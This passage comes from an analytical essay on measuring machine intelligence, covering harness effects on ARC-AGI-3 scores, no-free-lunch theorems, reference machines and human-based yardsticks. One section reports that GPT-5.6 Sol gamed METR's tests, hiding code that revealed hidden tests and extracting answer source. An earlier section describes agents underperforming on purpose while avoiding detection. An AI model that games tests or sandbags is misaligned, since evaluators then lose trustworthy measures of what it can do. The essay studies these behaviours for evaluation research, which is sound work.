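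If the setting has an undo button, a ruinous action only wastes an attempt. The bold solver then finishes a ten-step task in about 17 attempts on average, and the cautious one in about 33. Without the button, the bold solver gets through each step with probability 0.6/0.7 and finishes about 21% of its tasks. The cautious solver gets through each step with probability 0.3/0.31 and finishes about 72%.

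The coach's method also requires parts that can be separated. Wang contrasts two kinds of *oracle*, a source of answers that a program can consult. When a query is repeated, a stationary oracle's probability of giving each answer stays the same. An agentic oracle may keep hidden notes between queries, pursue a goal or change files. An examiner can ask a stationary oracle the same question a hundred times and count the right answers. An agentic oracle may answer differently the second time because it remembers the first, so its score on one question can depend on earlier questions.

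The agentic oracle's budget is also hard to check. Two calls may look equally short to the examiner even though one triggered a quick lookup and the other a long search. If she can reset the oracle's notes and files before each trial and record all its computation, she can still test it as a solver. Otherwise she can only score the solver, notes and files together.

### Test-takers that don't try

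Suppose a pupil takes a test of twenty questions with four options each. She could answer 18 of them correctly, but she doesn't care about the result. She works through the first five and ticks boxes at random for the rest. She can expect about 4.5 marks from the first five questions and 3.75 from the others, for a total of about 8. In the formal model, her goal is to get out of the room, so that is the problem her solver is given, and it solves that problem well.

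Her score accurately describes what she does on unrewarded tests, which a teacher may want to know, but it badly underestimates what she can do. Barack and Jaegle handle this case by including motivation among the conditions for showing intelligence, so an intelligent agent succeeds when it's motivated to. That seems right, but it means the examiner can't interpret a low score without knowing whether the pupil was motivated. Paying the pupil for right answers would help the examiner find out. If her score jumps to 18 the next day, she probably lacked motivation the first time, since she is unlikely to have been taught that much overnight.

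An artificial agent that pursues something other than the examiner's reward has the same problem, and offering it money may not help. The examiner can sometimes detect an agent that is trying to fail. Someone who guesses at random on forty questions with four options each has only about a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting every one wrong, so a score of zero suggests that the test-taker knew enough to avoid the right answers. An agent aiming for a mediocre score can avoid being detected this way by getting a plausible number right.

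A high score that an agent earns honestly and without much luck shows that its solver is at least that good. A low score may mean that the solver is poor, but it may also mean that the agent didn't care about the task or had other plans.

### Subgoals that help with almost any goal

One way around this problem is to look for achievements that agents with very different goals would all want. Suppose one machine's goal is to make as many paperclips as possible and another's is to make staples. An examiner who counts staples will think the paperclip machine is stupid, but both machines could make more of their product with more electricity, steel and money. Researchers call such subgoals *convergent instrumental goals*, and one proposal is to define an agent's intelligence as its tendency to achieve them. Because this definition refers to a tendency, an agent that plans well but has bad luck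 can still count as intelligent.

The proposal gives a fair result for the two machines, and it has an advantage over universal intelligence, because an agent doesn't have to care about a reward signal to score well. It fits other cases less well, such as answering a single maths question. Some agents are much better at this than others, though it requires no electricity or steel beyond what the agent already has. Gathering resources looks more like a result of intelligence in long projects, which would make it a possible measure of intelligence but not a definition. A defender can rightly reply that marking the maths answers directly would again penalise an agent that answers wrongly on purpose, but that doesn't explain how to score an agent that answers correctly and gathers nothing.

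The proposal also works best for very capable agents. A spider and a bee sense and control different things, so they have few subgoals in common. Agents start to compete for the same resources only when they can use those resources for many purposes. An examiner comparing two ordinary programs may therefore find nothing that both of them need.

The measure isn't independent of goals either. Suppose two agents have the same solver and $1,000 each, which they can spend on paperclips now or invest and double every year. The patient agent values a paperclip next year at 0.9 of a paperclip today, so waiting a year is worth 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 times as much as spending now. The impatient agent values it at 0.4, so waiting is worth only 0.8 times as much. The patient agent invests and the impatient one spends everything, and both choices are correct given their preferences. After ten years the patient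 agent has 1,024 times its original money and the other has none. An examiner who counts resources would mistake this difference in patience for a difference in intelligence. An agent that wants to stop existing as soon as possible would do even worse, however good its solver.

The examiner could instead count how many different goals an agent can reach. This raises a new difficulty with the paperclip machine, which will never steer towards a world without paperclips, even though the rest of the machine might do so easily if an engineer replaced its goal. But an examiner who scores the machine without its goal is scoring something very close to a solver.

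### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

The dispute over ARC-AGI-3 began with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 7.8% with the official harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of this low score to how the harness handled memory. After every move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again each turn from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest parts.

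OpenAI changed both settings. Its own harness kept the reasoning and used *compaction*, which summarises old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and its output shrank by a factor of six. OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score for its own product, but the explanation is plausible, since few people could learn a strange game if they forgot their plans after every move.

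ARC Prize, which runs the test, replied that a standardised approach without settings from particular companies keeps comparisons fair, according to The Decoder. By the time it tested GPT-6 Astra, it was reporting both kinds of result. Its Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. Its Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction. ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort in each. The runs with the adapter were cheaper, at roughly $17,000 to $23,000 each against $26,000 to $50,000 in the Standard harness, and they scored far higher:

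| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. In the table, going from no effort to maximum effort adds 27.5 points with the Standard harness but only 1.9 with the adapter, where the score was already close to 100%.

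The model also matters a great deal. Press reports, including one by TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but the two scores came from different harnesses as well as different models. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%. Replacing Sol with Astra therefore adds about 55 points, and giving Astra the adapter adds another 37.

According to ARC Prize, the Standard harness shows how models compare when they all have the same minimal interface, while the adapter shows how well a model does with the features its developer designed for it. This policy is sensible, but identical conditions aren't always neutral. If a school makes every pupil write with the right hand, its left-handed pupils will get worse marks than they deserve. In the same way, a harness that discards hidden reasoning does more harm to a model trained to rely on it.

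Some of a harness's contribution may also come from the model. In a third harness, PRO-LONG, Astra could write and run code. In a maze game with guards, it wrote a program for navigation, then others for combat and for predicting where the patrols would go. ARC Prize accurately treats the result as the joint performance of the model and its tools, but Astra wrote these tools during the game, whereas OpenAI's engineers designed compaction beforehand. Under Chollet's theory, the model would get credit for the maze program and the engineers for the compaction.

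### Cheating and the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol

A score can also change when the model, the harness and the tasks stay the same. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the *time horizon* of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Sol often cheated on the software tasks. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In some attempts, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another task, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

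METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with its standard harness. It then calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | beyond the tasks' reliable range |

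METR normally counts cheating as failure. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, this gives Sol an estimate of 11.3 hours, roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The highest estimate is nearly seven weeks of full-time work. METR doesn't regard any of the three estimates as a robust measurement. It judged that Sol wasn't far beyond the best existing models based partly on other benchmarks and the long-term trend.

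The estimates vary so widely because a horizon depends on where the success rate crosses 50%. Suppose a model attempts twenty tasks that each take a person 40 hours. It solves eight honestly, fails six and cheats on six. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the examiner discards the six cheating attempts and 70% if cheating counts as success. Forty hours is beyond the model's horizon if cheating counts as failure, but within it by the other two methods. Discarding attempts also left METR with no data for several of its informative long tasks.

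Counting cheating as failure makes sense if the score is for the agent. An employer who asks for a working program and gets a trick that makes the tests pass hasn't got what she asked for. But such a score is weak evidence about the solver, because an agent that cheats may have been able to do the work honestly. Counting cheating as success doesn't measure the solver any better, since finding the answer in a badly protected file may take much less skill than writing the program. It scores the solver on a different problem, that of making the tests pass by any means.

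A better estimate of the solver would need tasks without such loopholes, or instructions under which the model doesn't try to use them. METR believes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so even this habit doesn't come from the model alone. (METR tested Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its post. METR says that it didn't change its conclusions as a result.)

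### Crossing models with harnesses

Testing several models in several harnesses could help with these disputes by showing how much of the variation in scores comes from the models, the harnesses and their interaction. Results from late 2026 allow a rough version of this experiment. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports ARC-AGI-3 scores for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon with and without an adapter, and a score for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in the Standard harness. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Fable at 97.72%, presumably with an adapter, because its scores for the other two models match the ones Faisal reports with an adapter.

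| Model | Standard harness | Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

The average of the six scores is 82.75. The total variation, which is the sum of the squared differences between each score and this average, is about 1,982. Replacing every score with the average for its harness and repeating the calculation gives 1,470, so the harness accounts for about 74% of the variation. Doing the same with the average for each model gives 267, or 13%. The remainder, about 12%, is the interaction between harness and model.

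Faisal writes that the software around a model can change its score as much as the model itself, and in this table it changes the score much more. But a large harness effect is no reason not to credit the solver. If an adapter added exactly 30 points to every model's score, the harness would account for much of the variation, but the differences between the models would stay the same. The comparison becomes unreliable only if the harness helps some models more than others. Here that interaction is almost as large as the difference between models. It also changes which model ranks higher, since Fable leads GPT-6.2 Astra by about 11 points in the Standard harness but trails it by about 2 with adapters.

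Part of this interaction comes from the scale's upper limit. Fable had only 18.8 points left to gain, so it couldn't have matched Gemini's gain of 47.7. The models look more alike when compared by the share of missing points the adapter recovered, which was 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 95% for Gemini and 88% for Fable. Harder games would leave more room for improvement, making it easier to tell whether some models really benefit more than others.

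The shares also depend on which models are compared. ARC Prize lists several recent models with scores below 3%. Adding a fourth model that scored 2% in both columns would raise the models' share from 13% to 85% and cut the harness's share to 9%. A statement such as "the harness explains 74% of performance" therefore means little without a list of the models and harnesses compared.

A more serious weakness is that each company's adapter is different, so the right-hand column contains three harnesses. A proper experiment would run every model in every harness several times, to separate interactions between model and harness from chance. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and co-authors won a prize for a method that gives a model a complete record of what it has seen and done and lets it search the record with code. This harness would suit the experiment because any model that can write code could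 use it. Adding the games as a third factor would help to test Barack and Jaegle's claim. If the order of the models kept changing from game to game, a general ranking would be of little use.

Some combinations of model and harness may be impossible to test. An adapter preserves hidden reasoning in a form that its own company's model can use but a rival's probably couldn't. If developers train models and harnesses together until neither works without the other, researchers will still be able to compare complete agents, but they won't be able to swap out the model to measure its contribution.

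## Whether any choice of problems and weights is neutral

Running every model in every harness on every game would produce a table of scores. To turn it into a ranking, somebody would still have to decide how much each game counts. The other measures need the same decision. Universal intelligence halves an environment's weight for each extra bit needed to describe it, a test based on difficulty needs a rule for choosing the questions at each level, and Chollet's formula leaves the list of tasks and the value of each task to the person measuring. Leaving a problem out gives it a weight of zero, so that is also a decision about weights.

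No solver is better than any other if we try to be fair by including every possible problem and counting them all equally.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that any two search algorithms perform equally well when one averages over all possible problems. The theorem has four conditions:

- A problem is a function that assigns one of finitely many values to each of finitely many points.
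- The algorithm learns only the values of the points it has visited, and it never visits a point twice.
- Performance depends only on the sequence of values the algorithm has found, and not on how long it took to compute anything.
- Every function counts equally.

In symbols, let sₐ(f) be the first m values that algorithm a finds on the function f, and let c be any way of scoring such a sequence. Then for any two algorithms a and b, and any score k,

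number of functions with c(sₐ(f)) = k equals number of functions with c(s_b(f)) = k.

Suppose three boxes stand in a row, and each is either empty or holds a prize, so there are eight possible arrangements. One searcher opens the boxes from left to right, another opens them from right to left, and each stops at the first prize they find.

| Contents of the boxes | Boxes opened, left to right | Boxes opened, right to left |
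|---|---|---|
| empty, empty, empty | no prize | no prize |
| empty, empty, prize | 3 | 1 |
| empty, prize, empty | 2 | 2 |
| empty, prize, prize | 2 | 1 |
| prize, empty, empty | 1 | 3 |
| prize, empty, prize | 1 | 1 |
| prize, prize, empty | 1 | 2 |
| prize, prize, prize | 1 | 1 |

Each column contains four 1s, two 2s, one 3 and one failure, so over the seven arrangements with a prize both searchers open 11/7 boxes on average, or about 1.57. A cleverer rule for choosing the next box wouldn't help, because opening a box reveals nothing about the unopened ones. For example, if the left box is empty, four arrangements remain, and the middle and right boxes each hold a prize in two of them.

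The same reasoning works for any number of points and values. Wolpert and Macready point out that someone looking for the highest point of a landscape does no better on average by climbing than by descending. In most of the landscapes that the theorem counts, unlike the hilly ones we imagine, the height of each point is unrelated to the heights of its neighbours, so there are no slopes to follow. The theorem gives a precise form to Newell and Simon's claim that no searcher can be more intelligent than another at finding solutions scattered at random.

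Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, proved a similar result for agents. He considered environments with a fixed number of internal states that never return to a state they have left, and weighted them all equally. For every environment that gives a reward of 1 for some action in some state, another gives 0 there and is otherwise identical. An agent can't tell the two apart until it has acted, and it will never be in that state again. So if the possible rewards are 0 and 1, every agent averages exactly 0.5, including one that acts at random. Hibbard argues that the physical universe never repeats a state either, because of the second law of thermodynamics. If so, the restriction to such environments is less artificial than it looks, and the equal weighting is the unrealistic assumption.

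### What breaks the tie

*A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions* (Igel and Toussaint, 2004) shows that the tie survives unequal weights if and only if any two functions that differ just by a reshuffling of the points have the same weight. In the example, the three arrangements with one prize must have the same weight as each other, and so must the three with two prizes. Counting "prize, prize, prize" a hundred times favours neither searcher. But if "prize, empty, empty" counts double, the searcher who starts on the left needs 1.5 boxes on average and the other needs 1.75.

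Few weightings satisfy the condition. If we pick a set of arrangements and weight its members equally, the tie holds for only 15 of the 255 possible sets with three boxes, and for 2,047 of about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ with ten. Igel and Toussaint conclude that we can't expect the condition to hold in practice, which seems right. The theorem applies to the silent safe, but the safe with the clicking lock violates the condition, because a random reshuffling of the million combinations would destroy the pattern that the clicks reveal.

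The theorem implies that a solver's advantage always comes from a match between its method and the weighting. It doesn't imply that all solvers are equally good at the problems people face. Wolpert and Macready describe performance geometrically, as how well an algorithm is "aligned" with the problems it is applied to. For example, decades of research on routes like the courier's have produced algorithms aligned with the routes that researchers care about.

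Knowing that the problems have *some* pattern is not enough to choose a solver. The searcher who starts on the left wins if "prize, empty, empty" counts double, but the other wins if "empty, empty, prize" does. Wolpert and Macready also show that all algorithms tie again if one averages over every possible weighting. One can therefore work out mathematically which solver is best for a given weighting, but mathematics alone doesn't determine the weighting, which has to be defended as a forecast of the problems a system will meet or as a judgment about which ones matter.

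Legg and Hutter's weighting breaks the tie because it favours simple environments. With a million boxes, the arrangement in which every box in the left half holds a prize has a short description, but almost every reshuffling of those prizes has a very long one. They justify the weighting by Occam's razor, but Hibbard doubts that the principle applies to testing as it does to prediction. He says that a program used for prediction is an answer, and shorter answers are better. A test uses the program as a question, and longer programs pose harder questions, which arguably deserve more weight.

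### A reference machine with chess built in

Even if simple environments should count most, which environments are simple depends on the reference machine. In the earlier example with three environments, a simple learner scored twelve times as high as a perfect chess program because chess had a complexity of 10 bits and therefore very little weight. Suppose a new reference machine runs chess whenever a program begins with 1, ignoring the rest of the program, and when a program begins with 0, runs the rest as the old machine would. Chess now has a complexity of 1 bit, and the other two environments are each one bit more complex than before.

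| Environment | New complexity | New weight | Added to specialist's score | Added to generalist's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching game | 4 bits | 1/16 | 0 | 0.0375 |
| Slide | 6 bits | 1/64 | 0.0031 | 0.0063 |
| Chess | 1 bit | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Total | | | 0.5031 | 0.0938 |

The chess program's score is now more than five times the other agent's. Neither agent has changed, and the weights still follow Legg and Hutter's rule.

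Hibbard proved that this trick works for any environment. His machine also runs the chosen environment when the program is "1", but it requires a long string of zeros before any other program. The chosen environment then has half of the maximum possible total weight, and all other environments together can be given as little as one wants. An agent's universal intelligence on such a machine is approximately half its success in the chosen environment.

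Changing the machine can reverse the order of two agents, even though it changes every Kolmogorov complexity by no more than a fixed number of bits. Each extra bit of complexity halves a problem's weight. The new machine adds at most 1 bit to any complexity and saves at most 9, so one agent's score can fall by a factor of 2 while another's rises by a factor of 2⁹, or 512. The order is guaranteed to stay the same only if one agent scores more than 1,024 times as high as the other, and the generalist led by a factor of twelve. A translator between two ordinary programming languages might take thousands of bits, and the bound would then guarantee almost no ranking. Legg and Hutter themselves warn that the choice of machine can change the order of agents.

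### Leike and Hutter's result

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that for any policy a computer can carry out, even doing nothing, some reference machine puts the policy's score as close as one likes to the highest possible. It also proves that AIXI, the agent designed to get the highest score, can get nearly the lowest if it plans with one machine and is scored with another. The paper's version of universal intelligence discounts later rewards and admits slightly more environments than the original.

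It is easy to choose weights that give a particular agent a low score. Suppose an agent's first action is always "left". We define an environment in which going left first leads to a reward of 0 forever, while any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. We then choose a machine that gives this environment 99.9% of the weight. The agent scores at most 0.001, and any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. Leike and Hutter use this construction to give AIXI a low score.

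Making one particular policy nearly the best takes more ingenuity, because the reward has to depend on everything the agent does. Take the policy of always resting at the bottom of the playground slide, which earns only about a fifth of what climbing does. The construction goes as follows:

1. Start with the ordinary mixture of all environments, weighted by some respectable reference machine.
2. Define a new environment that behaves exactly like this mixture for as long as the agent does what the resting policy would do. The first time the agent does anything else, the reward drops to 0 for ever.
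3. Choose a reference machine that gives the new environment 100 times the weight of the ordinary mixture.

Under this weighting, an agent that climbs has a 100 in 101 chance of losing everything. Its expected reward is therefore at most 1/101, even if the ordinary mixture would otherwise give it the maximum reward of 1. Resting is the best plan unless its expected reward is no more than about 1% of the maximum. Leike and Hutter call this weighting the *dogmatic prior*. Making the chance of escaping punishment small enough brings the resting policy's score within any chosen margin of the top score, although the top score itself may not be high.

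An agent that plans with the dogmatic prior also can't correct it by learning. As long as the agent rests, the new environment and the ordinary mixture produce the same observations, so the evidence never changes the odds between them. The agent could tell them apart only by climbing, which it never risks doing.

The choice of reference machine matters more for an agent than for a pure predictor. A predictor that starts with an odd reference machine makes some extra mistakes, but their number has a fixed limit, so they hardly matter in a sequence of a billion symbols. The sequence continues whatever the predictor says, and the predictor learns from every mistake. An agent's mistakes can be irreversible or keep it away from the evidence it needs. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states that no theorem can show that the choice of machine is unimportant for AIXI.

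A measure that ranks doing nothing near the top is clearly a bad measure of intelligence, so Leike and Hutter's result doesn't show that every choice of machine is equally good. But the reason for rejecting such a measure has to come from outside the mathematics of universal intelligence, which provides none.

### Attempts to find a fair choice

The most popular proposal is to require a natural or very simple reference machine. Legg and Hutter discuss limiting the machine's complexity, which would rule out a machine with a complete set of chess rules inside. But measuring that complexity itself requires a reference machine. Leike and Hutter describe Markus Müller's attempt to avoid this circularity. He let machines simulate one another, with shorter translators making a simulation more likely. He looked for a stable long-run distribution that would single out the natural machines, but no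 such distribution exists.

Another idea is to require short translators in both directions between the chosen machine and a standard one. Someone again has to pick the standard, and the requirement doesn't exclude dogmatic machines very well. The dogmatic machine with odds of 100 to 1 needs only 7 extra bits to run the standard machine's programs. The translator in the other direction mainly has to describe the standard machine and the favoured policy, and the policy "always rest" has a short description.

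Legg and Hutter have also suggested letting agents train on samples from the test before taking it. An agent as powerful as AIXI would then learn the examiner's weighting, however strange, and do well on any machine. This is a good answer for AIXI, but it doesn't help us compare more limited agents, which may learn one machine's typical environments more easily than another's.

Hibbard proposes restricting the environments to programs written in an ordinary programming language, with a fixed amount of memory and a minimum and maximum length. The minimum prevents a handful of tiny programs from dominating the score. The maximum makes the number of environments finite, so the examiner can give complex ones as much weight as simple ones, or more, and allow agents more time to learn them. He would also use numbers for observations and actions, because similar actions then tend to have similar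 results, as they do in the physical world. These rules stop one environment from taking half the weight, but the examiner must still choose the language, both limits and the weight of each length. Hibbard acknowledges that the choice ultimately rests on intuitions people have formed by living in the physical world.

Bennett, who regards Leike and Hutter's result as a symptom of separating software from hardware, gives equal weight to every task expressible in a fixed vocabulary. He argues that any other weighting would imply that the environment prefers some goals to others. But equal weights depend on how one divides up the possibilities. In the example with the boxes, the two searchers do equally well if every arrangement of prizes has equal weight. One could instead give equal weight to four cases: the leftmost prize is in the left box, in the middle box, in the right box, or nowhere.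 If each case's weight is then split equally among its arrangements, the searcher who starts on the left needs 2 boxes on average when there is a prize, and the one who starts on the right needs only 1.42.

A more practical answer is to draw the environments from the actual world. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) suggest that if the reference machine is complex, it should resemble reality closely enough that each challenge comes up as often as it does in life. The weights would then be facts that people could check. I think this is the best basis for a single number, though it doesn't make the number neutral. A delivery van in Lima and a submarine operate in very different parts of the same world. Frequency also isn't the same as importance. If a van crosses 10,000 quiet junctions for every child who runs into the road, then under a weighting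 by frequency, avoiding the child counts for about 0.01% of the score.

Another option is to report a profile, with a separate result for each environment, instead of adding up the scores. A buyer who needs a chess program can then look only at the chess result. A profile even ranks some agents without any weights, since an agent that does at least as well as another everywhere, and better somewhere, scores higher under any positive weighting. But Leike and Hutter proved that no agent has this advantage over another across all computable environments. For any two agents that would act differently in some situation, there is an environment that leads up to that situation, then gives a reward of 1 forever for the first agent's choice and 0 forever for anything else. Another environment rewards the second agent's choice in the same way. A profile can therefore rank agents only if someone chooses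 a smaller set of environments.

### Legg and Veness's sampled environments

Rigged machines show what could go wrong, but not how much the choice matters among machines people would actually use. Legg and Veness tried to find out by turning universal intelligence into a working test. Instead of calculating complexities, they generated programs from random bits, which made short programs more common without explicit weights. An agent interacts with each sampled environment for a fixed number of cycles, and its score is its average reward.

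Legg and Veness based their reference machine on BF, a programming language with only eight symbols, and added an instruction for random choices. Rewards ran from −100 to +100. They threw out any program that took more than 1,000 computing steps in a cycle, since it might never finish. One bit of each program determined whether all its rewards were reversed, so that an agent acting at random would score zero. Almost 40% of the programs had ten symbols or fewer, but once programs reached about 30 symbols, many of the environments looked incomprehensible even to Legg and Veness.

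They tested most agents on 10,000 samples. With 100,000 cycles per environment, the agents finished in the expected order. Random choice came last, followed by an agent that averages the reward of each action, then three versions of *Q-learning*, which keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action leads to in each situation. MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of AIXI, came first. In shorter trials, MC-AIXI ranked lower while the others kept their order. Its complicated model of the world apparently takes longer to learn, and attempts to make it score as well in short trials failed. So which agent ranked as most intelligent depended on the length of the trials, even though the reference machine stayed the same.

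Legg and Veness varied the size of the machine's alphabet and a few other details, and reported much the same results. They found it encouraging that the first and only machine they tried gave a sensible order. This is some evidence that finding a usable machine doesn't take luck. But small changes to BF don't show how a different language would affect the results. They note that a Lisp-like machine would favour environments built from lists, and a Prolog-like one would favour environments with logical rules.

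In *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems*, Vadinský (2018) repeated the experiments. The simpler agents' results corresponded well to the originals, but those of MC-AIXI, which had originally ranked highest, differed. Changing the number of available actions also had some effect, contrary to the original report. He judged the test reliable overall, but found that it depended on its reference machine, was sensitive to its settings, and showed only small differences between agents.

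### People against Q-learning

In *Comparing humans and AI agents*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) gave people and a program the same simplified version of the anytime test, which did not adapt to the candidate. Each environment was a small network of cells. Two characters, Good and Evil, moved through it in a repeating pattern, leaving positive and negative rewards, and the candidate had to work out which was which and where to go. Scores could range from −1 to 1, and random moves would earn 0 on average.

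Twenty PhD students and staff from a university department each took a test of seven environments, with three to nine cells each and 350 moves in total. They saw coloured squares and neutral symbols, so that nothing like a skull would identify Evil. On the same twenty tests, Q-learning scored 0.259 on average and the people scored 0.237, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The reported statistics are compatible with anything from a lead of about 0.05 for the people to a lead of about 0.09 for Q-learning, so the experiment didn't establish that the two were equal. But it didn't find the large human advantage that most people would expect.

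The result depended partly on preparation. The researchers had chosen Q-learning's two settings by trying 400 combinations in 1,000 sessions each, on similar environments, whereas the people had no preparation. It also depended on the kind of problem. Good and Evil followed their patterns regardless of what the candidate did, and Legg and Veness suspect that such simple random patterns suit algorithms better than people. The test still measured something, since both people and Q-learning scored lower when the patterns were harder to compress, with correlations of −0.26 for people and −0.44 for Q-learning.

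Insa-Cabrera and colleagues concluded that the test was at fault. They didn't consider Q-learning very intelligent, and they thought the weighting gave too much importance to very simple patterns and almost none to rich interaction. They wanted a new distribution of environments, with more room for social skills and for knowledge that builds up over time. Insa Cabrera (2011), in *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales*, had set as a criterion for the test that differences in score should match the real differences one expects between people and programs. This is a reasonable way to spot a bad test, and was probably the only way at the time. But the researchers had built the test to find out the ranking, and they judged its weighting by whether it produced the ranking they expected.

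## Whether human resemblance has really been removed

Judging a test by whether people beat Q-learning at it uses humans as an indirect standard. A measure can also depend on people more directly. People can judge how closely a system's output resembles a human's, as in the imitation game. They can supply the problems, so that the test contains only things people understand and can do. Or the score can be measured in units of human effort. Removing one of these dependencies doesn't remove the others.

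### People as judges

Ng (2025), in *On the Definition of Intelligence*, proposes a definition meant to apply equally to humans, animals and machines. Intelligence, on this view, is the ability to take examples of a concept and produce further examples of it. Let S be the given examples and Ŝ the ones the system produces. A *distinguisher* f gives every item a number between 0 and 1, and σ combines the numbers for a whole set, for instance by averaging them. The system is intelligent with respect to the concept, within a tolerance ε, if

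Δ = max over f of | σ(f on S) − σ(f on Ŝ) | ≤ ε.

Suppose a system imitates drawings from a film studio. One critic gives the originals an average score of 0.9 and the imitations 0.85. A second critic gives averages of 0.9 and 0.7. The larger gap is 0.2, so the system passes if the tolerance is 0.25 and fails if it is 0.1.

The formula doesn't mention humans. The Turing test is the special case in which the examples are human replies and the distinguishers are human judges. In the C-test, another special case, the distinguisher is an answer key. The definition therefore doesn't require human judges, but it shares a fault with the imitation game because it rewards likeness to the examples. A machine that only copies the examples it was given gets a perfect Δ of zero, while a machine that plays chess brilliantly will fail if the examples are mediocre games and the distinguisher rates skill.

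### Core knowledge in ARC

A program can mark ARC, but people come in through the choice of tasks. Chollet based them on a theory from developmental psychology called *Core Knowledge*, which holds that humans are born with four sets of assumptions:

- Objects hold together, continue to exist when hidden, and affect one another only by contact.
- Some objects are agents, which have goals and pursue them efficiently.
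- Small numbers of things can be compared, added and subtracted.
- Space has distances, directions, and an inside and outside of things.

An ARC task may rely on any of these, but not on language, arrows or pictures of cats. In one task, a red shape moves until it touches a blue one. In another, the test-taker has to find the object that appears most often. The grids don't represent time, yet people easily see an input and its output as the start and end of a purposeful process, such as a line going around obstacles to reach a target.

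Chollet chose the list for fairness, since a machine without this knowledge would be at a disadvantage against people. He also points out that other primates share most core knowledge, so it isn't unique to humans. But he admits that psychologists haven't settled what people are born knowing, and that ARC may not capture it correctly.

A simple change shows how much the tasks depend on a human point of view. Moving all 100 cells of each 10-by-10 grid to new positions, using the same random rearrangement for every grid, would lose no information, because anyone who knew the rearrangement could undo it. But lines would become scattered dots, and people would find the tasks almost impossible. A creature whose senses had always scrambled the world in this way would find the new version easy and the original very hard.

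Human ability also limits how hard ARC's tasks can be. Every task in the original set had been solved by at least one of three people with high IQs. If 30% of such people can solve a task, the chance that at least one of three will solve it is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. For a task that 5% can solve, the chance is 14%, and for a task that no human can solve, it is zero. A machine can score 100%, but the test can't measure how far its ability exceeds that of people.

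Chollet also hoped to estimate each task's generalization difficulty from the results of many human test-takers and check whether these estimates agreed with his formula. If testers used the estimates as the scale, both the problems and the measure of their difficulty would come from people.

### The argument for a human scope

Chollet defends the human frame of reference and calls it "necessary". He begins with the no-free-lunch theorem, which implies that a system can be good only at some range of problems, and argues that this is true of human intelligence too. He compares human intelligence to physical fitness. People who run well also tend to do well at other sports, so one could calculate a general factor of fitness. But even the fittest person would die at once on the surface of Venus, so the factor is general only across the things that human bodies can do.

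Human minds have similar limits. People quickly find nearly the shortest route through a small number of points, apparently because the task resembles navigation. When asked for the longest route through the same points, they do worse than a crude procedure that always goes to the farthest remaining point. They are good at fitting flat shapes together, but they are worse at it in three dimensions and cannot do it in four. IQ tests miss most of these weaknesses because their designers have no reason to include tasks that nobody can do.

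He concludes that one can compare the intelligence of two systems only within a stated scope of tasks, and that human-relevant tasks are the only scope researchers can currently assess in a meaningful way.

The argument for stating a scope is strong, and the trouble with universal weightings supports it, but the argument that the scope must be human is weaker. A logistics company could compare route-finders on finding the longest routes as easily as the shortest, and the result would be meaningful even though people are bad at finding the longest ones. Chollet argues more convincingly that people wouldn't care about a system whose abilities had nothing in common with their concerns, which is a good reason to choose a human scope but doesn't make one necessary.

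### Human time as a unit

METR's time horizon uses people as the unit. Much of the dispute over GPT-5.6 Sol was about which attempts to count as successes, but the horizon would depend on people even if nobody disagreed about that. The method works as follows:

1. METR assembles tasks, mostly in software, that have a clear standard of success.
2. Skilled people attempt the tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. For tasks without such attempts, it estimates the time.
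3. The model attempts the same tasks, usually several times each, and METR records how often it succeeds.
4. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time.
5. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve can be written as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the human time for a task, h is the horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction is 1/2. If h is 4 hours and β is 1, the model has an 80% chance on a task that takes people 1 hour, a 50% chance at 4 hours and a 20% chance at 16 hours. If β is 0.5, the horizon is still 4 hours, but the model has an 80% chance only on tasks of 15 minutes or less.

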